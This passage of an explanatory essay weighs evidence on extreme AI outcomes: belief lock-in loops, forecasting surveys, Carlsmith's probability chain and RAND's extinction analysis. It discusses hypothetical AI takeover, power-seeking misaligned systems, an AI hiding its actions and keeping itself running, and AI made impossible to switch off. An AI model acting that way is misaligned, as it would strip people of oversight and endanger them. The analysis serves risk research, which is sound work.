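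How fast the pressure rises also matters. If pressure on the lake is at 7 and rises by half a unit a year, people have six years before the lake tips at 10. If it rises by two units a year, they have 18 months, which may be less time than it takes to pass a law. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. It suggests that human institutions have survived despite contradictory values partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and that AGI would remove this margin by speeding everything up. This too is a conjecture, and AI might also help people notice problems and respond faster.

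People may increasingly use AI to manage natural systems, for instance by controlling irrigation, fishing or pollution. This could prevent tipping points, but it could also make AI impossible to switch off safely. For example, an AI might run treatment plants that cut the pollution flowing into a lake from 12 units to 9, which keeps the lake clear. If people switch the AI off for long enough, the lake turns green, and returning pollution to 9 won't clear it. If AI managed the world's food supply in the same way, people might be afraid to switch it off even if they no longer trusted it.

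The same AI could instead make people less dependent on it by helping them find a cheaper way to keep pollution low that they could run themselves. If the lake had already turned green, the AI could push pollution below 4 until the water cleared, and the lake would then stay clear at any level below 10. Whether AI makes a bad outcome permanent or reverses it depends partly on whether its users aim for a system that can last without AI.

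### Feedback between AI and human beliefs

AI systems learn from what people write, and people in turn learn from AI output. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In one mathematical model, an AI and many people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the average temperature of a distant planet. At each step, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells people the result, which they use to update their own. People mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence again each time the AI reports it back.

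Whether everyone eventually finds the right answer depends on the number of people (n), how much weight the AI gives each person's belief (a), and how much weight each person gives the AI's belief (b). A weight of 1 means as much weight as they give their own belief. If n × a × b is less than 1, repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is greater than 1, repeated evidence gets stronger and they never do. With 100 people, two weights just over 0.1 are enough to keep them from finding it.

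This happens for a similar reason as in the urn. If the product is 1.1, a piece of evidence counts 1.1 times as much after each trip round the loop, and about 117 times as much after 50 trips, so the first few measurements outweigh all the later ones and any errors in them become permanent. If the product is 0.9, the same evidence counts for almost nothing after 50 trips.

However, the theorem only rules out people reaching exactly the right answer. They could still settle on one very close to it. The threshold is also harder to cross than it looks, because people and AI systems usually give each individual less weight in a bigger group.

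Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with different opinions. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. They discussed four topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, opinions on every topic had clustered near one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions started balanced around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended around 0.9.

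This shows that such a loop can make AI agents agree, but the agents were copies of one model, and the researchers had told them to consult an authority. Real people have friends, experiences and other sources of information, and they can be stubborn.

The best evidence about real people comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and faster whenever a new version, trained on more recent human writing, replaces an old one.

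Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

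Their data also can't show whether people's beliefs converged, let alone whether they converged on something false. Two people who both ask about abortion add little variety to the data, even if they disagree completely. So researchers have observed that users' messages sometimes became less varied after an update, but permanent false beliefs have appeared only in the mathematical model.

Independent evidence can break the loop. People can check facts for themselves, and AI systems can learn from experiments or from mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A population that was wrong about a planet's temperature could send a probe to measure it. It is less clear what would correct the error if everyone, including the AI, had settled on the wrong moral views.

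## How scenarios of extreme outcomes are assessed

Lo and Zhao could run their model 1,000 times and count how often humans did well, but nobody can do that with the real future. Researchers instead write scenarios, look for safeguards that would have to fail, multiply probabilities or ask experts what they expect. Most of this work estimates how likely some bad outcome is, not how bad or good things could get.

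### Sudden and cumulative paths

A scenario is a story about how the future might go, with enough detail for people to check whether each event could lead to the next. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides scenarios of existential catastrophe from AI into two types. On a "decisive" path, an abrupt event such as an AI takeover ends humanity's prospects. On an "accumulative" path, many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

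Her main example of an accumulative path is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. If people had learned to ignore official warnings because of AI-generated fakes, and unemployment had emptied the government's budget, a cyberattack on the power grid could do far more damage than it would today.

A sudden takeover and a collapse need different safeguards. Testing each new model for dangerous abilities might prevent a sudden takeover, but it could miss a collapse caused by thousands of systems that had all passed.

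In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Kasirzadeh says there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative path less likely. That is fair, but it is not a reason to consider it equally likely. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that large-scale risks to society tend to build up gradually. Kasirzadeh co-wrote the review, which describes what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible.

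*Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' similar one for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out resistance. How people respond to a technology depends on what they believe about it as well as what it does, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

Fear of AI could therefore lead to laws that stop the harm early. It could also cause what the paper calls a "social singularity", serious conflict before anyone builds a superintelligence. These possibilities are a good reason to distrust any single story of steady decline. They widen the range of plausible futures but don't make the bad ones improbable.

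Scenarios can also mislead because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

A scenario can refute a claimed limit if it ends in an outcome beyond that limit, every step is possible, and the steps fit together. The lack of such a scenario doesn't establish the limit, because there may be worse outcomes that no one has imagined.

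### What would have to fail

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested one possible limit on how bad the outcome could be. Its researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to kill everyone. One of them, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

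The hypothesis held for nuclear war, because even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, the explosions, fallout and loss of sunlight would probably leave some people alive. It was weaker for engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, many in remote places, so an AI would have to hunt them down, but the researchers couldn't rule this out. The hypothesis failed for deliberate climate change, because an AI that could make and release enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases might leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

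To cause human extinction, an AI would need to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help or hide its actions from them, and keep itself running after society collapsed. This would take time, giving people a chance to notice. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could do great damage if people gave it the goal, the access and the authority.

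Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control wouldn't need special technology or have to hurry, because past genocides required only simple weapons and the AI could have billions of years to finish. Defeating humanity first would indeed remove most of the obstacles RAND identified, but someone would still have to show how an AI could gain permanent control and why it would then want everyone dead.

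Sienicki and Sienicki try to keep such questions apart. They trace a path from the first failure through its spread, people's failure to stop it and their failure to recover, and ask for separate evidence at each stage. Evidence that AI can disable a power grid, for example, isn't evidence that nobody could repair it. A disaster could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Gradual disempowerment needs its own path because it might not involve a disaster.

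They deliberately give no probability of extinction. They also describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but warn that nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. The gap might still be safe if it is growing, or already be dangerous if it is constant.

This kind of analysis is useful for finding safeguards, because blocking one essential step blocks the whole path. It is much weaker as evidence that no other path exists. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that any path people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He adds that a convincing description would be dangerous to publish, because someone might follow it. The vagueness that sceptics complain about is therefore partly deliberate.

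Nielsen asks whether physics allows a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way for one person to destroy the world. A process that spreads by itself may need very little energy to start, although people often assume that such destruction would need enormous amounts. For example, about 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

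If a recipe for ruin exists, people's safety depends on AI failing to find it, refusing to share it, or sharing it only with people who never use it, and Nielsen doubts all three. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, and scientists he has asked disagree, so his argument leaves the physical limit on harm unknown.

### Multiplying probabilities

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of a path to catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he divided the path into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

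| Step | Carlsmith's original estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
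| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot. If each of the six steps has a probability of 80 per cent, the total is 26 per cent. If each has a probability of 60 per cent, the total is under 5 per cent. Two people could therefore consider every step more likely than not and still differ more than fivefold about the conclusion. In Carlsmith's table, raising only the two 40 per cent steps to 80 per cent would quadruple the total to about 21 per cent.

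One objection to multiplying the steps' probabilities is that the steps are correlated. Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each step has a 95 per cent chance of happening if it is hard and a 65 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step's average chance is 80 per cent, and multiplying six of these gives 26 per cent. But the correct chance that all six happen is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41 per cent.

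Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each estimate is supposed to take the earlier steps into account. If the first five steps have happened, alignment is probably hard, and the probability of the sixth should be about 91 per cent instead of 80. But people find it difficult to imagine five surprising things happening and then revise their opinion of the sixth, so their estimates may be too low.

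Another objection is that Carlsmith's argument may leave out steps or whole paths to catastrophe. If he omitted a safeguard that had an even chance of working, including it would halve the overall probability. But his argument covers only AI that seeks power. If there were three other independent paths to catastrophe, each also with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one of the four would be about 19 per cent.

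How someone divides up the problem can also affect the answer. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. If they instead list six things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen, again at 80 per cent each, the chance of disaster is only 26 per cent. Working through the problem both ways is a good check on whether the individual estimates make sense.

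The calculation gives only the chance of passing a single threshold. It doesn't distinguish a comfortable but powerless humanity from endless torture, and it has no equivalent steps for estimating the chance of a very good future. The sixth step also depends on a moral judgement about how bad disempowerment would be.

### What experts expect

Survey respondents don't need to agree on how an outcome would come about, because each can weigh all the paths they consider plausible. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,704 researchers divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability was 10 per cent for "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) and 5 per cent for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The means were 23 and 9 per cent.

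The average respondent thus put about a third of their probability on the two extremes and two-thirds on the outcomes between them. This is weaker evidence against the all-or-nothing view than it seems, because "extremely good" could mean a cure for cancer or 20 billion flourishing galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, those two outcomes are at opposite ends of the scale.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the common complaint that worried people were more likely to take part in its survey. The organisation wrote to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk, and 15 per cent responded. Even among those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although people who have barely considered the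 question may not have informed answers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the talk began, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. The questions weren't identical, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but most of the gap is probably due to who chooses to attend such a talk.

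Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates for human-level AI differed by about 69 years depending on whether they were asked about tasks or whole occupations. The median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as forthcoming. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the previous year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports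 that experts on average gave an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans. That question measured the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad. Separately, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The panel's next two surveys covered catastrophes and benefits. Respondents imagined either slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, or rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

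| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Life expectancy in the United States in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow 5 per cent a year in 2050 if progress was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 per cent. Average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most cases.

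These benefits are modest by the standards of the debate about superintelligence. Bostrom's model assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years if things go well, while the median expert forecasts 95 years, even after 70 years with AI that can outperform the best humans. The experts may expect the kinds of bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, or they may not have thought through what such AI could do.

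A median can also hide extreme views. If 51 experts out of 100 expected a life expectancy of 95 and the other 49 expected 1,000, the median would still be 95. Scores on the life satisfaction scale can't go above 10 however good life becomes, so a flat forecast is poor evidence that the future can't be much better than the present.

On the bad side, "over 10 per cent of people" includes both a disaster from which humanity recovers and extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the risks a chance of more than 10 per cent if nothing changed, and five if practical safeguards were in place. Those five included cyberattacks and concentration of power. A million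 deaths is about one person in 8,000, so these results provide almost no information about outcomes near the bottom of the scale.

Asking about many risks separately may also raise the total estimate. The experts gave each risk a more than 5 per cent chance. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 70 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered any AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage, and its median answers imply a chance of only about 15 per cent by 2031. The risks overlap and the two groups answered different questions, but such a large gap is a reason to be careful with either number.

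### How accurate the forecasters have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

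The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. The institute plans to check again when the 2030 questions resolve, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Even then, skill at predicting events a few years away may not carry over to events without precedent.

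Progress in AI has surprised many experts. In a 2025 survey by the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the proof is computer-checked. The proof doesn't refute a 30 per cent forecast, but people who were surprised by how soon it came have some reason to revise their other forecasts about AI. They have less reason to revise their forecasts about extinction, which also depends on what capable AI would do and how people would respond.

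Forecasts can also be misreported. The panel's first report said that experts gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone who was 51 per cent sure that the figure would be 30 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who was 99 per cent sure. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

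### Where optimists and pessimists part

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring 22 people who disagreed about AI risk closer together. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12 per cent. Months of structured discussion produced little agreement, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because some knew facts that others didn't.

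Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used two language models to turn each guest's remarks into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third to combine the results. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in unstated premises, which about three-quarters of the arguments needed. Two people checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196.

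The models compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the points where the arguments first diverged. About 40 per cent of these points concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about current technology, but they differ on how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep changing itself, and thinks people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. More generally, the optimists tended to treat AI as something people design, while the pessimists treated it as something whose behaviour emerges in ways people can't foresee.

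This suggests that research could reduce the disagreement, for example by testing whether weaker AI systems can reliably catch stronger ones. But podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Values may also matter less in this debate because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Guests would probably disagree much more about values if asked whether filling 20 billion galaxies with happy people would be billions of times better than filling one.

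### Whether the numbers mean anything

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he personally thought AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported this after one of his colleagues had resigned over similar concerns. Christiano then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

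The journalist Amanda Shendruk objected that a figure like a 10 per cent chance of extinction sounds scientific but has no data behind it. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on many different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. People also easily lose track of the conditions attached to such figures. For example, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) first gives a researcher's timeframe as "within the next decade" and later as "by 2030".

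AI Impacts replies that people can't avoid guessing about the future. A government that decides not to regulate AI is acting as if the risk is small, even if it never writes down a number. Giving a number exposes disagreements that words can hide, since 0.12 and 20 per cent could both be described as "a small but real risk". A number doesn't make the guess more reliable, though, and AI Impacts itself treats its survey results as rough estimates.

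Nielsen considers the "probability of doom" misleading because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He has heard people at AI companies talk about the probability as though their own choices made no difference. A convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster, which would make the warning look wrong.

Some forecasts depend on a choice, such as how fast to develop AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, which gives people a reason to care how fast AI develops. The comparison doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, because the two imagined worlds may differ in other ways. Even so, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers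 wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises both the estimates and what people infer from them. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that many high estimates rest on thin arguments. For example, he thinks Carlsmith gives too little support for the claim that misaligned AI would tend to seek power over people. A defender could use Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal to explain why an AI might want power, but not to show how strongly the systems people actually build will seek it.

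Thorstad also argues that a high risk can make preventing extinction less valuable than it seems. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4v. Removing the risk for this century alone raises that to 5v, a gain of v. If r is 1 per cent, the value rises from 99v to 100v, and the gain is again v. At any level of risk, making this century safe is worth only one extra century, because the same risk returns in the next.

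The usual reply is that the risk may fall sharply once humanity survives a dangerous period. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, making this century safe is worth 200v, where v is the value of one century. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a steep fall. Aligned superintelligence might cause one, but people who rely on this need to argue for it separately, because a high estimate of today's risk doesn't imply that later centuries will be safe.

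Even an accurate probability of catastrophe would leave out most of what people need to know about the range of outcomes. Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent and score catastrophe at 0. If one expects futures without a catastrophe to score 0.9 on average and the other expects 0.01, the expected score of the future is 0.81 for the first and 0.009 for the second. To compare their views, a survey would have to ask how likely they think outcomes in each part of the scale are, including the part below zero, and how they think value grows with resources.
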